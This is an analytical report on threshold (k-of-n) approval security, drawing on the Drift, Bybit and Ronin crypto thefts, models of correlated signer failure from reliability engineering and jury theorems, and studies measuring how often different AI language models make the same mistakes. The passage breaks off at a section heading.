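Drift was an exchange on the Solana blockchain. Any two members of its five-member Security Council could approve changes to its rules. On 1 April 2026, attackers used two of these approvals to make themselves administrators. They then introduced a fake token as collateral, removed the limits on withdrawals and emptied the exchange within minutes. The next day, Garcia (2026) reported a loss of $280 million. Blockworks' *Velocity Token Transparency Filing* gives a later figure of about $295.7 million.

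The attackers had prepared for months. Mondaq's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, says they began approaching Drift's staff in autumn 2025, posing as a trading firm. They met staff at industry conferences, took part in working sessions and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Drift, quoted by The Hacker News, said the false identities included employment histories and professional networks.

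*Drift Attributes $280mn Exploit to North Korean Hackers, Outlines Security Overhaul* summarises the results of an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, which Drift published on 3 June. Mandiant blamed a North Korean group. The attackers used deception to get approvals from at least two council members, and did not exploit a flaw in Drift's program or steal the recovery phrases for the members' keys.

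It is less clear what the two members believed they were doing. The security vendor BlockSec suggests phishing or misleading requests for signatures, whereas Coinspeaker's *Drift Says $270M Crypto Hack Was a Six-Month North Korean Intelligence Operation* reports that the attackers obtained the approvals through contributors' compromised devices. The difference affects the remedy, because an independent display might have exposed a false transaction but would have done less to protect a member who read the true one and believed a false explanation for it.

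The approvals also lasted too long. A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid until somebody uses or cancels it. (This nonce is public, unlike the secret one in a Schnorr signature.) Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack* relays the company's timeline. On 23 March, durable nonce accounts linked to two council members and to the attackers appeared. Four days later, Drift moved the council to a new multisig because one member had changed. By 30 March the attackers again had access to two of the five approvals, and they used them on 1 April.

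A 3-of-5 rule at Drift would have forced the attackers to deceive a third member. Each deception takes extra work and creates another chance that someone will mention an odd request to a colleague. Raising k would therefore have helped more at Drift than at Bybit, where the attackers altered a page that all the signers used, but it would probably not have stopped people who had spent six months winning the staff's trust. A durable nonce let them collect one approval and keep it while they worked on the next member, just as a thief can collect key shares over several years if the holders never refresh them.

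If approvals expire, the attackers have to deceive all k members within the same period. This makes a slow campaign harder, but gives little protection if the members routinely approve each other's requests within minutes. In November 2026, Solana developers proposed removing durable nonces, with deactivation planned for 2027. According to *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026), this would force exchanges and custodians to rethink offline signing. Carrying a transaction to a disconnected device and back can easily take longer than the 90 seconds or so that a transaction without a durable nonce remains valid.

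A limit of several hours would probably suit most offline signers better than either 90 seconds or no expiry. If the members could not all respond in time, they would still be locked out and have to start again. IANA accepts much longer gaps between signing with the root key and using the signatures, but it keeps those signatures in secure storage. At Drift, the attackers could choose when to use the approvals.

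### Delays and the power to cancel

Separate custody, a second display and expiring approvals each address one of the three thefts much better than the other two. A delay between approval and execution could have helped in all three, but only if someone had checked the action during that time and been able to cancel it.

| Remedy | Ronin | Bybit | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate custody | Yes, if it had kept the fifth key out of reach | No, the signers used their own keys | No, the attackers deceived the members themselves |
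| Second display | No, the attackers signed without asking anyone | Probably | Only if the members misunderstood the content |
| Expiring approvals | No, the attackers could sign at any time | No, the attackers needed no stored approvals | Yes, by making the attack harder |
| Delay and power to cancel | Only with better monitoring | Probably, if somebody read the order independently | Probably |

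Four Pillars, a research firm, found that Drift's waiting time between approving a change and executing it was set to zero seconds, so the second approval also executed the takeover. Range, a security vendor, claims that the council's move on 27 March had removed an earlier delay of 24 to 72 hours. This claim needs confirmation from Drift, because it would mean the exchange lost its best remaining defence five days before the theft. With a one-day delay, the other three members could have seen the pending change on the public blockchain and raised the alarm.

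A withdrawal delay is useless without monitoring, as the Ronin theft shows. The company had no proper system for tracking large outflows and discovered the theft only after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. A two-day delay would have ended before anyone noticed the theft. The company said its rebuilt bridge would require human involvement for withdrawals as large as the stolen ones. This slows a few customers with large balances, while smaller withdrawals can remain automatic.

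At Bybit, anyone checking the pending transaction would have had to read it directly from the blockchain, since Safe's page could have shown them the same false version as before. A day's delay would have mattered little for a transfer that the exchange makes every two or three weeks, but it could have mattered much more in an emergency. After the theft, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and Zhou said that Bybit processed all the withdrawals within 12 hours. It could not have done so if it had needed reserves that were subject to a 24-hour wait.

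The delay is less disruptive if it applies only to rare and powerful actions. Drift could have delayed changes to its administrators without slowing trades. But administrators sometimes need to repair a flaw at once, and a public waiting period would expose the flaw to thieves before the repair took effect. An exchange with such a delay therefore needs a quick way to pause.

Pausing a blockchain can limit a theft even after attackers have taken control. In September 2026, someone spent $20,200 on voting tokens for Neutron, a blockchain no longer under active development. This was enough to win a vote and take over two applications that held $9.5 million. Neutron's operators paused it, and validators then paused the connected Cosmos Hub network. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the thief escaped with $1.8 million. The pause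 also made everyone else who used Cosmos Hub wait about 24 hours.

During the pause, the validators also moved about 1.73 million of the network's ATOM tokens from the attacker's wallet to a multisig controlled by several companies. Few people will object in this case, but the same power would let validators take tokens from an innocent owner. Whoever holds a power to cancel should therefore be able to stop a pending action but not redirect the money.

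It also needs its own threshold, low enough to avoid the slowness that hurt Resolv but not so low that one corrupted member can block everything. For example, a council of five could let any member hold up an action for two days and require four approvals to override the objection. One honest member who noticed in time could then stop attackers with two approvals, while a single corrupted member could only delay the other four. However, two members acting together could block any action by objecting to it and refusing to override the objection.

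## How much protection independent and diverse signers add

At Bybit, the attackers got three signatures by altering one web page, so the second and third signers added almost no protection. An organisation choosing k and n would like to know how much protection each additional signer will add. Probability theory gives an exact answer if the signers fail independently, meaning that one signer's failure doesn't change the probability of another's. It also shows how quickly the protection shrinks if their failures are correlated.

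### The chance that k signers fail

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of getting any one signer to approve a false request, and five signers fail independently. The chance that three particular signers fail and the other two refuse is 0.01³ × 0.99², just under one in a million. There are ten ways to pick three signers out of five, so exactly three fail in about 0.00098% of attacks. Adding the much smaller chances that four or all five fail brings the total to 0.00099%, or about one attack in 100,000.

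If each signer fails with probability p, the general formula is

P(at least k of n fail) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, …, n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j signers out of n. This is the binomial formula, and it works for lockout too, which takes n − k + 1 missing signers. If each signer is unavailable 5% of the time, at least three of the five are missing 0.12% of the time.

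| Rule | Wrongful approval, if each signer fails 1% of the time | Lockout, if each signer is missing 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 4.9% | 0.00003% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.098% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.00099% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.000005% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00000001% | 23% |

Each step down the table makes wrongful approval at least 50 times less likely and lockout at least ten times more likely, so the best k depends on what each failure costs. For example, suppose an exchange expects one serious attack and one urgent transfer a year, and would lose $100 million if the attack succeeded and $100,000 if the transfer failed. Its expected annual loss is about $98,000 under 2-of-5, $1,100 under 3-of-5 and $2,300 under 4-of-5. Even though a theft costs a thousand times as much as a lockout, 4-of-5 is too strict, because theft is already so rare under 3-of-5 that the extra signer adds more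 in expected lockout losses than it saves in theft.

### When a tenth of the risk is shared

These tiny percentages assume that signers fail independently. A common-cause failure occurs when one event or shared weakness makes several signers fail at once. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry has led the study of such failures, starting with a 1975 guideline, because these failures can undo the benefit of backup equipment.

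The simplest way to include common-cause failures is the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of each component's failures that comes from the common cause. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, the model assumes that every component in the group fails when that cause occurs.

Suppose beta is 10%. Each signer still fails about 1% of the time, but 0.1% now comes from a cause that all five share, such as a flaw in the one brand of signing device they use, and 0.9% from causes of their own. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the shared cause leads to wrongful approval 0.1% of the time, and separate failures of three or more signers add 0.0007%. The total is about 0.1%, which is a hundred times the rate with independent signers but a tenth of the rate with one signer.

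Raising k barely changes this figure. A 5-of-5 rule would also fail 0.1% of the time, and so would 60-of-100, because the shared cause compromises every signer at once. Halving the chance of that shared cause would halve the total. Once an organisation has a threshold of about three, finding out what its signers have in common is likely to be more useful than recruiting more of them.

Shared causes also make lockout more likely. If a tenth of each signer's 5% unavailability comes from one cause, such as the travel restrictions that kept IANA's officers at home in 2020, the chance of lockout under 3-of-5 rises from 0.12% to about 0.6%.

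The model is crude because a real shared cause may affect only some of the signers. An altered web page deceives only the people who use it, and if only two of the five signers do, it cannot defeat a 3-of-5 rule unless a third is compromised some other way. More detailed models give separate probabilities to causes that disable two, three or more components, but they need more data, and few organisations know even their own beta. The 10% used here is an assumption, and the example shows only that a small fraction of shared failures can contribute more risk than all the independent ones.

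### Juries and the effective number of votes

Signers who judge a request are in effect voting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem on the reliability of majority votes. Suppose that a group chooses between two options by majority, and that each member is right independently with the same probability, greater than one half. Then a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, in a group of five 68%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If each member is right less than half the time, a larger group is less likely to be right. At 40%, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

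The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the conclusion that a huge group is practically infallible, because real voters are not independent. A secret ballot stops them from influencing each other, but they may all have heard the same lying witness. They may also share a language, methodology or hypothesis that steers them towards the same answer, or sit in the same hot, noisy room. If one voter is wrong, it is more likely that something misled the others too.

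Error correlation is the degree to which signers err on the same cases more often than independent signers would. For a pair of signers, a number ρ can express it, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Suppose that n signers have equally variable votes, each with variance σ², and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average vote has a part from the n individual votes and a part from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

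(n·σ² + n(n − 1)·ρ·σ²) / n² = σ²·(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is the number of independent, equally informative voters whose average would vary as much as that of the actual panel. Five signers with a correlation of 0.25 are worth 2.5 independent ones. Twenty are worth about 3.5, and no number of them is worth more than four, because m can never exceed 1/ρ. Going from five signers to twenty therefore adds only about one independent vote. Lowering the correlation between the original five from 0.25 to 0.1 would add slightly more.

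### What a correlation leaves out

The effective number of votes measures how much an average varies. An organisation cannot use it to work out how often k signers will fail together, because very different patterns of failure can have the same pairwise correlation.

If three signers each fail on 10% of requests, with zero correlation between any two of them, each pair fails together on 1% of requests. All three might fail together on the same 1% and otherwise fail only one at a time. Or each pair might fail on a different 1%, so that all three never fail together. In both cases, the correlation is zero and the effective number of votes is three.

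| Pattern of failures | All three fail | At least two fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs fail on separate requests | 0% | 3% |
| Full independence | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Pairs fail only when all three do | 1% | 1% |

The last pattern is ten times as dangerous as independence under a 3-of-3 rule, but it is the safest of the three under a 2-of-3 rule. An organisation that has measured only pairwise correlations can't tell which pattern it has, so it needs to count how often k or more signers accepted the same bad request.

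### Hard cases

Signers can make correlated errors even if they share no employer, supplier or office. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that errors are correlated whenever some cases are harder than others. They were studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a computer uses the majority output.

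Let θ be the share of all possible teams whose program would fail on a given input. If two teams are picked at random, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ². If the programs failed independently, it would be the square of the average θ. The difference is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee considered equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

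Suppose that a tenth of requests have a 10% chance of fooling any given signer, and the rest have none. Each signer then fails on 1% of requests. Two signers who work separately both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of requests, ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. Three all fail on 0.01%, a hundred times the rate expected under independence. Once one signer has failed, the request must be one of the hard ones, so the next signer has a 10% chance of failing too, rather than 1%.

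In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and only a tenth of the programs fail on even the hardest inputs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17 programs. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so the example shows how large the error from assuming independence could be, but not its usual size.

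If a request is so misleading that most signers would accept it, adding signers to a majority vote makes it more likely to be approved. A forgery that fools 60% of signers gets past a single signer 60% of the time, past a majority of five 68% of the time, and past a majority of a very large panel almost always. A higher threshold helps, because a forgery that needs approval from all five signers would succeed only 8% of the time, provided that they examine it separately.

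Eckhardt and Lee proved that majority voting still beats a single program on average if such traps are rare enough. Inputs on which 60% of programs fail must be no more common than inputs on which 40% fail, inputs on which 70% fail no more common than inputs on which 30% fail, and so on. A recent jury theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has essentially the same condition, called "tendency to competence".

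### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumed that all the teams came from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller extended it in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to teams that use different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that in this version a higher authority forces the teams to differ, rather than hoping that they will differ if they work separately.

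Each method now has its own pattern of hard cases, θ_A and θ_B. The chance that one program of each kind fails on the same input is the average of their product:

average of θ_A·θ_B = (average θ_A) × (average θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

With a single method, the covariance is a variance and cannot be negative, but with two methods it is negative if the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. The programs then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood reached the same conclusion in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, using a model he generalised from hardware.

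For example, one signer could telephone the supplier to confirm the bank details on an invoice, which would catch a thief who has changed the account number. Another could compare the amount with the contract and the delivery records, and so catch a supplier who has charged twice. Suppose that a tenth of requests are hard for each method, and that it fails on 10% of those and never fails on the others. If no request is hard for both methods, the two signers never fail together. If half of the requests that are hard for one are also hard for the other, they fail together on 0.05% of all requests, five times the rate for independent signers. The pair does better than independent signers only if this overlap is less than a tenth.

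Mixing methods is a fairly safe choice even if nobody knows the overlap. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, so a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. But if method A is much better, two signers who both use A can still fail together less often than a mixed pair. Littlewood and Miller also found the best way to distribute methods in certain systems that fail only if every version fails, but they found no simple answer for a majority of three. The strongest results therefore apply to rules that require every signer to approve.

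### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the theory in a large experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They wanted to know whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers were already relying on such programs. Two controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, for instance, and the system disconnected if they disagreed for too long.

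Twenty-seven students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, using 15 mostly geometric conditions. The students could consult books but could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

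Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and the same California program failed with it every time. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one in the whole experiment.

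About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suspected that programs shared faults because parts of the problem were hard for everyone, and did not think the specification was to blame. Eckhardt and Lee's model also assumes that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

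Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the students in the experiment had followed a "casual programming process" and that the programs were small and poorly tested. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

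In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics' study had not reported how often its programs failed together. It had also given its programmers a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity. A NASA study of 20 programs also rejected independence, even though it used methods close to the critics' and had one of them on its team. This strongly supports Knight and Leveson. A stricter process may well produce fewer faults, but nobody had shown that it makes the remaining ones independent.

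Both of their papers reject the assumption of independence only for one small application, which is a narrower claim than some readers took from them. Neither paper claims that voting is useless. According to the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average and a majority of three failed on 0.004%, so voting made failure about 17 times less likely. The programs' individual failure rates imply that, if the programs had been independent, a majority of three would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs.

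*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI tools that write software. It used 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with a prediction of 115. Among the programs that failed at least once, 158 pairs came from different tools, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

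Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the approach is useful. However, a single program caused 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Without it, the average for one program would have been about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Of all possible groups of three, 68% never failed. The others failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them contained at least two programs with the same mistake, which a majority vote can't correct.

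### Judging diversity by what signers share

Few organisations can measure how often their signers fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that diversity clearly helps to some degree, but that the dependence between versions is hard to assess. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need. Signers have the same problem at much lower levels of reliability. To be 95% confident that its signers approve fewer than 0.1% of false requests, a company would have to plant about 3,000 false requests and see none approved, which would take 58 years at one a week.

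An organisation can instead look for causes of joint failure. For each thing its signers have in common, it can imagine the event that would make them fail together and count how many signatures that event would yield. A flaw in one supplier's devices affects everyone who uses them. An employer can order its staff to sign, and a break-in at its offices may expose all their keys. A court or government can compel or block the signers in its jurisdiction. Signers who get their information from the same screen or document will all be deceived if it is falsified, and those who use the same checking method will all miss whatever it doesn't cover. Shared incentives are easy to overlook. A banker, a lawyer and a founder may have different employers and training, but if they get paid only when a deal closes, they have the same reason to approve it.

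Suppose that a 3-of-5 rule protects an exchange's reserves and the signers are as follows.

| Signer | Employer | Signing device | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Exchange | Maker 1 | Exchange's web page |
| Ben | Exchange | Maker 1 | Exchange's web page |
| Chloe | Audit firm | Maker 1 | Exchange's web page |
| David | Audit firm | Maker 2 | His own copy of the blockchain |
| Eva | Law firm | Maker 2 | Exchange's web page |

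A flaw in Maker 1's devices would yield three signatures, and an altered web page could yield four, even though no employer has more than two signers. If Chloe used a device from a third maker, and she and Eva checked requests on their own copies of the blockchain, no single event in the table would yield more than two signatures, unless the three private copies ran the same faulty software. These changes would cost much less than recruiting new signers. The same count shows which events could block the reserves, since three missing signers are enough for lockout under this rule.

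The method finds only the causes that somebody thinks of. Chainflip's validators had different owners, but hardly anyone would have listed the networking library that they reportedly all ran. The method also works better for some causes than others. Putting signers in different companies and countries directly addresses theft, orders and court rulings, because these affect a particular organisation or place. It helps less with honest mistakes. The students who made the same errors were at universities on opposite sides of the United States, and the AI-written programs that failed on the same inputs often came from different tools and were in different languages. To reduce shared mistakes, signers should do different checks on different information.

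### Another signer or a higher threshold

An organisation can get more protection by raising k or by adding signers who are not affected by the existing shared causes. Suppose five employees have the 10% shared risk from before, and two outsiders are available. Each outsider also fails 1% of the time and is missing 5% of the time, independently of everyone else.

| Rule | Wrongful approval | Lockout |
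|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 employees | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 employees | 0.10% | 2.3% |
| Any 3 of all 7 | 0.10% | 0.0006% |
| Any 6 of all 7 | 0.002% | 4.4% |
| 3 of 5 employees and 1 of 2 outsiders | 0.002% | 0.37% |

Requiring a fourth employee adds almost no protection and causes more lockouts. Adding the outsiders to the pool without changing k makes lockout very rare but does not reduce wrongful approval, because the five employees can still reach the threshold without them. The outsiders reduce wrongful approval only if the rule requires at least one of them to sign. A 6-of-7 rule does this, but it often blocks legitimate requests because only one signer can be absent. Requiring three employees and either outsider gives the same protection with a twelfth of the lockouts. IANA's ceremonies similarly require both staff and outside officers.

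Raising k is the better choice if the signers' failures are mostly separate, as they may have been at Drift. With five fully independent signers, going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 makes wrongful approval about 200 times less likely, whereas adding a signer without raising k makes it more likely. A new signer who reads the same page and asks the same questions as the others adds no diversity, so adding one to raise k helps little more than requiring another existing signer to approve.

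A diverse signer can be useful even if they are less accurate. Take the signer who fails on 10% of the hard requests and 1% overall. If a second signer with the same strengths and weaknesses must also approve, the chance that both fail is 0.1%. A second signer whose errors are unrelated to how hard the first finds a request could fail ten times as often, on 10% of requests, and still protect equally well against wrongful approval, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The diverse signer might also refuse more legitimate requests, which this calculation leaves out.

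Adding a weak signer makes wrongful approval more likely if their approval can replace a more careful signer's. Three independent signers who each fail 1% of the time have a 0.03% chance of wrongful approval under a 2-of-3 rule. If the organisation adds a fourth who fails 20% of the time and still requires only two approvals, the chance rises to 0.6%, because the attacker can now succeed with the weak signer and only one careful one. If it requires three approvals instead, the chance falls to 0.006%. Adding one signer and requiring one more approval can never make wrongful approval more likely, as long as the original signers stay as careful as before, because any three of the four must include at least two of the original three. However, it does increase the risk of lockout.

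Adding weak members can make a majority vote less accurate, even if they are right more often than not. Three independent experts who are each right 90% of the time reach the right decision by majority 97% of the time. If two people who are right 55% of the time join them with equal votes, the figure drops to 93%, because when one expert is wrong, two mistaken newcomers are enough to outvote the other two experts. Condorcet's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that every voter is equally competent.

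## How often different AI models make the same mistakes

An organisation that needs more signers could ask several AI models to review each request. A model costs far less than another director or auditor, but it adds protection only if it makes mistakes on different requests from the existing signers. To measure how often language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make the same mistakes, researchers have given many of them the same questions and compared their wrong answers.

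### Separating shared mistakes from shared knowledge

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors, will give the same answer on 82% of the questions, nearly always because both are right. High agreement between good models is therefore no sign of a shared weakness, and researchers have to look at the mistakes separately.

One method is to count how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. If a question has three wrong options, two models picking among them at random would match one time in three. This baseline is often too low, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore adjusts the expected rate for how often other models choose the same wrong answer to that question.

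Another method is to record whether each model was wrong on each question and calculate the correlation between the two records. If both models err with probability p and their error correlation is ρ, they err together with probability

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong on 1% of questions if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.4, they would both be wrong on 4.6%.

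For signers who can only approve or refuse, the error correlation between models is more useful than a count of identical answers. The count shows whether models choose the same wrong option, but not how often they are wrong together. The error correlation measures that, though it treats two different wrong answers as the same failure. This limitation doesn't matter for these signers because each request has only one wrong answer.

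### Hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

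Some pairs of models nearly always gave the same answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.9% of such questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An organisation that chose these two models because they came from different companies would have gained almost no diversity.

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each characteristic affects how often two models make the same mistakes, holding the others constant. Two models from the same company gave identical wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. The estimates also imply that two models whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average give identical wrong answers more often than two models of average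 accuracy. The difference is 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 points on Helm, where it is six times the effect of sharing a company.

Shared mistakes also matter when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues had models mark each other's answers. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. Some markers especially overrated models from their own company.

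### Nine models worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of the kind an organisation might assemble. It had nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3, and DeepSeek-V3. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. For every item, 100 people had answered the same question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The 1,000 items from each dataset included equal numbers with low, medium and high disagreement among these people.

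| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Majority of the nine right | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single model right | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Expected majority if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

Nine models with these correlations are worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of votes. On MNLI, an average group of five was worth 1.96, so the other four added about a fifth of a vote in total. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) repeated the measurement with 32 models on tasks from the same source and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

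The best single model did about as well as the panel on MNLI and clearly better on the other two datasets. However, Kohli could identify that model only by checking the answers. An organisation without a good test set doesn't know which model to trust, but a vote at least protects it from relying on the worst one.

Changing the wording of the instructions, the order of the labels or the amount of randomness in the answers barely affected the result. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation on MNLI to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. This may be because the models reason in similar ways, so longer reasoning more often leads them to the same wrong conclusion.

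The expected figures in the last row of the table already allow for some items being harder than others. Kohli sorted the items into three levels of human disagreement and simulated independent models at each level. This closed only 6.8% of the gap between 94% and 72%. But human disagreement is a rough guide to how hard an item is for models. Items that people find easy may still differ greatly in difficulty for models, so shared difficulty could explain more than 6.8% of the gap.

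### What requiring unanimity buys

On MNLI, all nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. They all chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and were split between wrong labels on the other 22. The panel was therefore unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%.

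Majority voting gave an answer to every item and was wrong on 280. Requiring unanimity avoided 251 of those mistakes, but it left 681 items undecided, and majority voting had answered 430 of those correctly. Kohli also reports accuracy for each way the votes split, so readers can calculate the results for thresholds between a majority and unanimity.

| Matching answers required | Items decided | Wrong answers | Share of decisions that were wrong |
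|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 977 | 268 | 27% |
| 6 of 9 | 832 | 191 | 23% |
| 7 of 9 | 656 | 123 | 19% |
| 8 of 9 | 497 | 67 | 13% |
| 9 of 9 | 319 | 29 | 9% |

Each additional vote required made the decisions more reliable, but none reduced errors as much as independent signers would. If the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of the unanimous answers would have been wrong. The actual error rate was some 450 times higher. The majority answer was right about 2.6 times for every time it was wrong, while a unanimous answer was right ten times for every error. Unanimity is therefore moderate evidence that an answer is right, and an organisation should not treat it as near-certainty.

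The models chose different wrong labels on 22 items, and that disagreement would have alerted an organisation that required unanimity. Approval decisions lack this safeguard because the only options are to approve or refuse, so signers who are all wrong always agree with each other.

However, Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. A panel that reviews mostly routine payments would probably be unanimous more often and wrong less often. The figures show how much unanimity helped on one demanding set of questions, so an organisation would have to measure its own rates.

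### Legal questions and numerical estimates

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models, including 2026 releases such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2. Part of the test was a set of 305 lawyer-reviewed multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models had no internet access. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

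The 87% figure is not directly comparable with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm, because the rate expected by chance depends on how one counts agreement. If 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models choosing wrong options at random would already average 67%. The figure still suggests that most mistakes came from a few tempting options.

A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which seems too strong, because the vote scored about nine points higher than the average model (75%) and only four of the 15 models did better. But at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often discarded a right answer.

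Combining models could help more with numerical estimates, since one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this with 15 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The models answered 529 questions that require a rough estimate of some quantity, typically about 350 times each. The repeated answers made it possible to separate the error a model repeats on a given question from the error that varies between attempts.

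For the median model, the repeated error accounted for 91% of the variance. Averaging several attempts can remove only the rest, so 30 answers from one model were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones, and their average was only 1.7% more accurate than a single answer. If the errors on each question had been as likely to be too high as too low, the improvement would have been at least 74%.

Using different models helped only a little. The errors of single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 different models would be equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of the five. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried did significantly better than a team made up only of copies of the most accurate model.

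They also let copies of the same model see each other's answers and revise their own. After two rounds, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93%, but the repeated error was practically unchanged. Models that agree after a discussion may simply have copied each other, so an organisation that wants to use unanimity as evidence should collect the answers separately.

### Whether choosing different developers helps

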